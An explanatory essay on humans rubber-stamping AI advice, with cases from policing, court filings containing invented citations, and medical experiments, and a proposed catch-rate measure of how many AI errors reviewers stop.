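# Rubber-stamped AI advice as de facto autonomous action

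## What rubber-stamping is and how it can be measured

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a lawyer reads an AI-written draft before filing it, and a police officer checks an AI-generated lead before requesting a warrant. Rubber-stamping means adopting such an output without examining it enough to notice errors. A person has formally made the decision, but an error takes effect much as it would if the system had acted alone.

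In one example from October 2025, West Midlands Police sent a written report to Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on safety at large events, about a coming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, recounts that an interviewee from the force traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that a language model has made up. Cooke also found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

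The group had already advised banning Maccabi's fans on 16 October, eight days before the report, so the invented match did not cause the ban. But the group meant to reconsider the whole question based on that report. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence", and that some of its claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating five people, including a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

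Copilot served here as an advisory system, one whose output takes effect only if a person adopts it. It had no formal autonomy, which is the independence a system has on paper according to its design, policy or legal status, because it could not send anything to the safety group itself. Effective autonomy is the independence a system has in practice, measured by how rarely a person's check would change a wrong output. Copilot had complete effective autonomy for the one sentence about West Ham.

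Rubber-stamping can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, but it can also have other causes. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, quotes an earlier study by Wagner and colleagues on people who "rubber stamp" an algorithm's work because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. They could have done this even if they did not trust the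 system.

### The assumption and the arithmetic

People tend to think AI advice is safer than AI action because a person can catch an error before it causes harm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) find this idea in a 2023 UK government white paper, which contrasts chatbots that need little human oversight with a healthcare system that only makes recommendations to a human. UK and EU data protection law has a related test, meaningful human involvement, for whether a person took a substantive part in a decision. Wilson and colleagues object that the phrase "human in the loop" often implies safety without any evidence of what the human does. They quote the scholar Ben Green, who called people's ability to oversee algorithms "an uninterrogated assumption".

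They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That is a strict yardstick. A doctor with an AI system may fall short of the system alone and still stop some of its worst errors, so the review does not tell us how many errors a checker stops. For that we need a quantity of its own, the catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that the person stops or corrects before they take effect. It enters a simple relation:

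**harmful outputs that take effect = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 50 get through. If they catch 10%, 450 get through, and if they catch none, all 500 do, the same as if the system had acted alone. A different system that acts without review but errs only 1% of the time would make 100 errors over the same number of decisions. Reviewers would have to catch 80% of the first system's errors to match that.

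This calculation does not include formal autonomy, a label that a designer or lawmaker can assign before anyone has used the system. The catch rate has to be measured, because it depends on the particular people using the system and the work they are doing.

For simplicity, the relation treats every wrong output as equally harmful and leaves out any check after the first reviewer. There is often a later check, such as opposing counsel, an appeal or an audit, which multiplies the remaining errors by one minus its own catch rate. That catch rate has to be measured on errors that earlier review missed, which are probably harder to spot.

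Reviews that share a label can differ greatly in the errors they catch, as the case of Angela Lipps shows. A facial recognition search wrongly linked Lipps, a Tennessee woman, to bank fraud in North Dakota after police in West Fargo ran the photograph from a suspect's fake ID through their software. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), West Fargo's detectives found too little evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo received the same lead, wrongly assumed that it came with surveillance photographs of the suspect, and sought charges. Lipps spent more than five months in custody. Her complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), states that prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer used bank records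 to show that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

Fargo's then police chief admitted mistakes in March 2026, but the city denies the allegations in the arrested woman's $10 million lawsuit and has asked the court to dismiss it, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports. The lack of a charge in West Fargo does not prove that its detectives recognized the match as wrong, since they passed it on. Still, the same wrong match led to no charge in West Fargo's case and to jail in Fargo's, although it was formally only a lead in both.

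### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about the catch rate comes from agreement rates, the time reviewers spend, experiments with planted errors, and harms traced back to an unchecked output.

The agreement rate is the share of all outputs, right and wrong, that the person adopts. The override rate is the remaining share, which the person changes or rejects. These are the easiest figures to obtain, because any organisation that records both the recommendation and the final decision can calculate them, but they are also easy to misread. Suppose an adviser gives 2,000 recommendations, of which 1,900 (95%) are right and 100 are wrong.

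| Reviewer | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs stopped | Agreement rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 100 | 95% | 100% |
| Overrides one in twenty at random | 95 | 5 | 95% | 5% |
| Overrides only right outputs | 100 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose an AI gives advice in 2,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 5% of the advice at random would agree about as often, and so would one who rejects 100 pieces of good advice and accepts all the bad advice. The perfect reviewer can be distinguished from the other two by how they handle the 100 cases of wrong advice, but not by how often they agree with the AI.

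If we know the error rate, the agreement rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs they override, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If officials override 1% of outputs and 5% are wrong, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. There is no similar lower limit, because a reviewer may override outputs often and still miss every error.

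Frequent agreement with a tool does not by itself show automation bias. Officers in Durham, in the north of England, frequently followed a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also have followed the tool frequently if they had checked each score carefully and it was usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, argues that good results don't prove judgement either, because people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may get good results by merely complying.

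Very short review times can expose rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves a file in five seconds when it takes ten minutes to read has not examined it. The time needed depends on the task. The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. A long review is weak evidence of a real check, because the reviewer may have spent the time on the wrong page or read only the machine's explanation.

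Experiments with planted errors come closest to measuring the catch rate directly, because the researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from an AI model. Three automotive experts had established the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing.

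The override rate alone could make participants look more vigilant than they were. They overrode 30.5% of the advice, whereas a perfect reviewer would have overridden 25%. Of the 30.5 percentage points, 20.8 were overrides of correct advice and only 9.7 were overrides of wrong advice, so participants caught about 39% of the wrong advice. Overriding at random at the same rate would have caught 30.5%.

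Mishra and colleagues also varied what people saw. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, they agreed with it 65% of the time. With the fullest display, which added separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications and an explanation for each, agreement rose to 74%, almost exactly the rate a perfect reviewer would have. A manager watching only the agreement rate would have thought the review was improving, but the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Differences in the catch rate across the four displays were not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the displays, however, the catch rate was significantly lower with separate assessments (35.8%) than without them (41.9%).

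A person who accepts a wrong AI output might have made the same mistake unaided, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the AI influenced them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases in which a person's initial decision differed from the AI's recommendation, and calculates separately how often people switched to correct advice and how often to incorrect advice. Where no initial decision was recorded, it compares people who received advice with a control group who received none.

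Such experiments are limited by how much they differ from ordinary work. The car buyers earned a flat fee, had nothing at stake, and saw an error in every fourth listing. A claims reviewer may see one error in a hundred cases, after months of good advice, and shouldn't be assumed to be as alert. A catch rate measured in an experiment may therefore not hold for other people, tasks or error rates.

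Cases of harm traced back to an unchecked output come from real work and can show in detail how a check failed, but they cannot show how often checks fail. For the Maccabi inquiry, Cooke's inspectors carried out 20 interviews and received about 200 documents. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a list from the American civil liberties organisation, names people whom police arrested after false facial recognition matches, including Lipps. It shows that the failure keeps happening, but calculating a catch rate would also require the number of false matches that officers discarded, and the list leaves these out because they led to no arrest. It also misses any wrongful arrest that nobody has connected to the software.

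### Ignoring good advice

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often measure the two separately, on good and on bad outputs, since someone who distrusts everything will do very well on the bad ones. Under-reliance is sometimes more common. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out correct. The balance depended heavily on the situation. When one AI confirmed a team's own wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%. The relation given earlier leaves out such losses because it counts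 only the errors that reviewers let through. The losses were large in the used-car experiment, where participants reached the right decision between 62% and 67% of the time, depending on the display, but would have reached it 75% of the time by accepting all the advice without reading it.

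## Invented citations in court filings

Courts keep an unusually good record of unchecked AI advice, because a judge who finds an invented citation often writes a decision about it. Lawyers support their arguments with earlier rulings, which they cite by name, volume and page so that anyone can look them up. A language model can make up a whole ruling or attribute made-up quotations to a real one. Either kind of invention can affect someone's rights only if whoever drafted the filing, the lawyer who signed it, the opposing lawyer and the judge all fail to catch it. Even then, an appeal court may undo the result.

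The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in Manhattan decided in 2023. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts that the judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later put the number at seven in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was attributed to a panel that included a real judge, but anyone who looked up its citation would have found a different case.

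### What the count of cases includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material that an AI had made up. He also includes some in which AI use remained an allegation. An entry need not involve a punishment. The 50 newest entries in late May 2026 covered eleven days of decisions. Only five recorded a monetary penalty, and twelve ended with a warning.

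The database has grown quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that it held 116 cases in May 2025. By late December it held 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's own page showed 1,522 in late May 2026, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 in October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by late November.

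The rate of new cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. The fourth-quarter figure covers little more than half the quarter, though, and cases discovered late will raise the recent counts. A fall could also mean that the errors have become harder to spot. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

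We cannot infer from the total how often lawyers check their filings. The database includes only invented citations that the signer missed and a court noticed. It leaves out the fakes that lawyers removed before filing, so we cannot calculate how often signing lawyers catch them. It also leaves out the fakes that nobody noticed, so we cannot calculate how often courts do. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, so the known invented citations could well be rare among AI-assisted filings. They could also be a small part of all the invented citations that lawyers have filed.

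The total also mixes lawyers with people who represent themselves. As of October 2026, Vaquill had counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People without a lawyer are the only reviewers of the AI's output before filing. They usually have no legal training and may not be able to pay for the databases that lawyers use. Only the lawyers' cases are evidence that professionals rubber-stamp AI output. Vaquill counted 4 of those from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October.

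### The drafter and the signing lawyer

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 of the American cases that involved lawyers, with court orders dated from June 2023 to October 2025. The lawyers came from 129 firms and public offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the material in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%. Pfefferkorn suggests that overworked lawyers with little support find AI tools especially attractive. The study does not show that small firms check less carefully than large ones, because that would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group produces. Small firms also make up much of the American legal profession.

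Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI products from Westlaw and three involved products from Lexis, both long-established legal research suppliers. Such products retrieve real documents and have the model answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, which reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such systems.

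Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. If each of 15 citations in a brief had an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the brief would have a 64% chance of containing at least one false citation. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower the share of briefs affected. Still, a lawyer who regularly files such drafts unchecked will sooner or later file an invented citation.

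Three appeal rulings from 2026 describe how lawyers came to file invented citations. In *Fletcher*, a lawyer appealed sanctions against a colleague whom a lower court had accused of suing without even a minimal investigation. The Fifth Circuit found 16 fabricated quotations in her reply brief, one of them attributed to the opponent's own brief, and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked how she had verified her claims, she at first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI.

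The judges then searched the free databases she named and could not find the quotations. They concluded that she had used AI for much or all of the brief and had taken no steps to verify its factual assertions. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming.

In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer represented a man appealing against a drug trafficking sentence. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, the lawyer told a staff member to upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw, and have it generate first drafts. He had only recently adopted the tool and did not sufficiently check its output. The principal brief misquoted and misdescribed earlier rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) reports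 that the Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the appeal and denied him payment for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

In the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche*, an asylum case, the opening brief cited two cases that do not exist. Varona (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* that the two lawyers had used unlicensed brief writers and had not checked the writers' citations. The lawyers blamed typographical mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. According to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, they eventually admitted that their writers had probably used AI without permission. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising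 before it for six months.

In both *Farris* and *Lnu*, the signing lawyer received a draft that someone else had prepared with AI. A rule requiring lawyers to check whatever they generate with AI would not have covered either signer, since neither had generated anything. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered requiring everyone who files to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the generated text. It decided that the existing duty to file accurate documents was enough and issued a reminder instead.

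Sanctions vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204, though some of these sums are the opponent's legal fees rather than fines. Another field in the database marks 116 of the entries as professional sanctions. The penalty depends partly on what the lawyer does after someone finds the error, so it is a poor measure of how careless the original check was.

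### The opposing lawyer

Adversarial litigation is an unusually good later check on AI fabrications, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for them. Exposing one weakens the other side's argument and embarrasses the person who made it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. As Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants noticed and wrote to the court again.

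However, the opposing lawyer can fail in the same way as the signer. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. According to the law firm Steptoe, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026 and blamed their "practice of blindly relying on technology". If AI use makes lawyers on both sides less careful, the signer's check and the opponent's check will tend to fail together, and the opponent's check will stop fewer errors than its usual catch rate suggests.

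The opponent may also have no brief left in which to point out the errors. This happened in *Fletcher*, where the errors were in a reply brief, normally the last written argument in an appeal. The judges themselves listed the errors in an order three months after the brief was filed.

### Inventions that judges adopted

When a judge relies on an invented case, one side's argument becomes a reason for a binding decision. This happened in the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), even though the opposing lawyer had done her job. A mother sought a protective order for her young son against his father, whom she accused of hitting the boy. The father denied it. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, supposedly a 2005 ruling on what counts as disturbing someone's peace. No such ruling exists at the citation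 given. A real case of that name concerns a request to change a custody order and is irrelevant here.

The brief also misstated the statute. California law lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough. They include causing bodily injury and putting someone in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, but the brief treated that fear as a requirement in every case. The mother's lawyer replied that *Enrique M.* did not exist as cited and that the statute had no such requirement.

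In December 2024 the trial judge ruled for the father, using both errors. The relevant part of the ruling was nearly identical to his lawyer's brief, except that it called the mother "Mother" instead of using her first name. It also reproduced a missing space after a section symbol, which led the appeal court to infer that the judge may have copied and pasted the text. The mother asked for a formal statement of the reasons for the decision, which the court was required to provide, but the judge never responded.

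The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment on 28 May 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. By then the refusal had stood for 17 months. The court decided only that it could not trust a result reached in this way, not whether the boy should have had protection. The opinion never mentions AI. Charlotin includes the case because the circumstances imply AI use, and lists both the lawyer and the judge as users. But the copied passage would explain the judge's part equally well even if the judge never used AI. Either way, the judge adopted the invention despite the opponent's explicit warning.

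In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial judge's order refusing to reopen a divorce. The husband had obtained the divorce in 2022 after giving notice by publication, a method for spouses who cannot be found. His wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist, and the judge's order repeated two of them. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, although the appeal court made no finding on who had inserted the fake cases. American trial judges often have the winning side draft an order for them to sign, so the judge is also reviewing someone else's draft.

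The wife pointed out the two fake citations on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not address this and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were bogus. Seven of the cases did not exist, and four were real but irrelevant to the argument. One of the invented cases supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeals court suspected that AI had been used but could only speculate. It cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500, payable to the wife, who by then had spent more than a year and a half trying to have the divorce reopened.

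A California dispute over a dog shows that even the losing side may help spread fabricated citations. The trial judge refused a man's request for custody and visits, relying on fabricated citations. The man's own lawyer drafted the written order and repeated the citations in it, according to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*. His side objected to them only on appeal. The opposing lawyer then defended one of the fake cases as real and blamed "inadequate database searches", in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces. The appeal court held that relying on fictional cases was an abuse of discretion, but it let the order stand.

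In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) uses the title phrase to describe how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. Each person who repeats the citation makes it look more reliable to the next. A lawyer has good reason to distrust an unfamiliar case in an opponent's brief, but much less reason to distrust one in a signed court order. These three inventions came to light because someone appealed. People who cannot afford an appeal may have to live with a similar order.

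### What limits the harm

Many clients whose lawyers filed invented citations have not lost their cases because of them. The Ninth Circuit granted the asylum seekers' petition in *Lnu* seven months before it suspended their lawyers. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the sanctions against the colleague in *Fletcher* despite the errors in the reply brief. *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit rejected on the merits a Mexican citizen's challenge to his removal and separately fined his lawyer $5,000.

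Clients can still lose time. Farris needed a new lawyer and new briefs more than five months after his first lawyer filed the principal brief, according to the dates in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*. Opponents and courts also spend hours on invented cases.

The damage usually stays within these bounds because opponents have a motive to check citations and can easily expose a fake case. CourtListener, a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project, can take a reader straight from a citation to the case, if it exists. The lookup doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument, which Hicks warns still takes a careful read.

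Liu and colleagues measured this difference by planting errors in excerpts from legal briefs, mostly federal appeal briefs written before AI drafting became common. They gave the excerpts to a checker built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web. The checker caught some kinds of errors far more often than others.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
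| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| A real case does not support the argument | 84.0% |
| The quoted words are not in the case | 82.6% |
| The page reference is wrong | 18.2% |

The figure for page references is low mainly because free databases often lack official page numbers. The table leaves out false alarms, and a checker that flagged many correct citations would be less useful than it looks here. Even so, software can now find nearly all of the errors that made *Mata* notorious. Lawyers who still file them have skipped a check that takes very little effort, for reasons that need a separate explanation.

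Easy checks do little if nobody has a reason to carry them out. Readers can look up a scientific reference about as easily as a court ruling, but a paper has no opposing lawyer with a reason to check it. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had stopped only a fraction of them. This figure comes from a systematic search, so it cannot be compared directly with Charlotin's count of decisions, but it does show that invented references can accumulate in large numbers where no one gains from exposing them.

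Some legal errors escape both protections. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Looking up the citations would not reveal these errors, because every cited case may be real. The opponent benefits from the mistake and has no reason to mention it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would notice, and if the signing lawyer does not, the client may lose the point for good without any court writing a decision about it.

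## Doctors given wrong suggestions

Medicine has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who looks for invented citations. Patients usually can't tell when their doctor has accepted a wrong AI suggestion, and may blame the illness for a bad outcome. Such mistakes leave few public records, so most evidence on how well doctors check AI advice comes from experiments.

### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

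*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got the suggestions as the model had written them, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

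Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The grade covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

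These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because only half of the second group's cases came with one. If that group matched the first group's 90.5% on the three unaltered cases, it must have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones to average 76.1% overall. Using the researchers' adjusted difference between the groups (18.3 points) instead of the raw one gives about 54%. Physicians probably caught wrong suggestions at a lower rate than either figure, because some never consulted ChatGPT, and any correct diagnoses they made didn't involve catching an error.

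The trial also had no group working without AI. The group that performed better received correct suggestions, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether warnings help. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each suggestion, which the researchers had derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. They may have checked poorly rated suggestions more carefully, or they may have trusted the traffic light over ChatGPT and so followed one automated recommendation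 instead of another.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 12 of 40 suggested ratings were wrong. On those 12 images, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. A rating that is too low can leave a cancer without follow-up, and one that is too high can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

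These percentages measure the catch rate almost directly, though they count a radiologist who rejected the wrong rating and chose another wrong one as a failure. The catch rate more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group rated most of the 12 images incorrectly. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI, so it is unclear how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

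Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham made that comparison in July 2026, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. Ten readers examined 60 cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers used the tool's real errors instead of planting them, choosing 14 cases in which it had missed the cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

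| Type of case | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the tool missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy woman whom the tool flagged | 21% | 39% |

With the tool, readers caught a median of 39% of its errors of either type. It made them much worse at finding the cancers it had missed, but better at clearing the healthy women it had flagged. The improvement may come from the scores the tool gives each area it marks, since a low score may reassure a reader who was already suspicious. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the tool marked three areas with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly wanted to recall her fell from six to two.

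The result fits a common worry that people search less carefully where a machine has found nothing. Eye-tracking cameras showed that when readers had the tool, their eyes paused only slightly less often and for slightly less time on cases with a missed cancer. Readers also always did the unaided round first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

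*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the errors that AI causes doctors to make from those that doctors and AI make independently. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid region held 260 spoken consultations, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases, with simulated patients whose voices and answers came from a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see diagnoses that an AI assistant suggested during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

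The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it. In 29 of these (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. Doctors therefore caught at most 43% of the wrong suggestions, since some of the other 22 diagnoses may have been wrong in a different way. But in the 47 consultations where a hidden suggestion was wrong, the doctor independently made the same error in 19 (40%). Most of the doctors who appeared to follow the assistant into an error might therefore have made it without seeing the suggestion.

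The remaining difference of about 17 percentage points is a sign of over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The adjusted estimate was compatible with anything from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase.

In the published counts, doctors agreed with the assistant's correct suggestions 82% of the time when they could see them and 64% of the time when they could not, assuming the assistant was right in all the remaining consultations. Showing a suggestion thus raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and 17 points when it was wrong, which suggests that the doctors had little ability to tell good advice from bad.

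The doctors still benefited, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice, since the rules forbade both groups from using other references. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

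The benefit was concentrated in hard cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter and fell by 8 points in the easiest. Some of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers defined hard cases as those that unaided doctors often got wrong. Cases where those doctors were merely unlucky would count as hard and then seem to improve with AI. But some of the pattern is plausibly real, because a suggestion can rarely help a doctor who would almost certainly have been right without it, and it could mislead them.

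### Replies to patients

Sending a message to a patient is closer to taking action than entering a diagnosis on a form in an experiment, because the patient may do what the message says. Many American clinics let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies, which have no effect until a clinician sends them.

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 such drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

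- One misspelled the name of a medicine. The patient could be confused about what to take, or could look up or ask for the wrong drug.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, which could lead someone to miss a dose or get it at the wrong time.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. A clot that travels to the lungs can kill.
- One gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. The child would need emergency treatment, and a family that stayed at home could lose vital hours.

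In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each of the four errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. They did not seem more likely to notice an error when it was more dangerous. Only five dealt with the draft that missed ketoacidosis, probably the most urgent of the four errors.

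Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. On average, about two thirds missed the error, so roughly a quarter must have edited the draft but left the error in. Because a physician can improve the greeting or shorten a paragraph without asking whether the medical advice is right, an edit is weak evidence that they checked it.

All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

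The catch rates in these experiments vary widely, but so do the tasks and the share of advice that was wrong:

| Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases | 50% | 54–62%, probably less |
| Rating mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 19.8% |
| Rating mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 45.5% |
| Reading mammograms with a commercial tool | 47% | 39% |
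| Diagnosing simulated patients | 36% | 43% at most |
| Replying to patients' messages | 22% | 33% |

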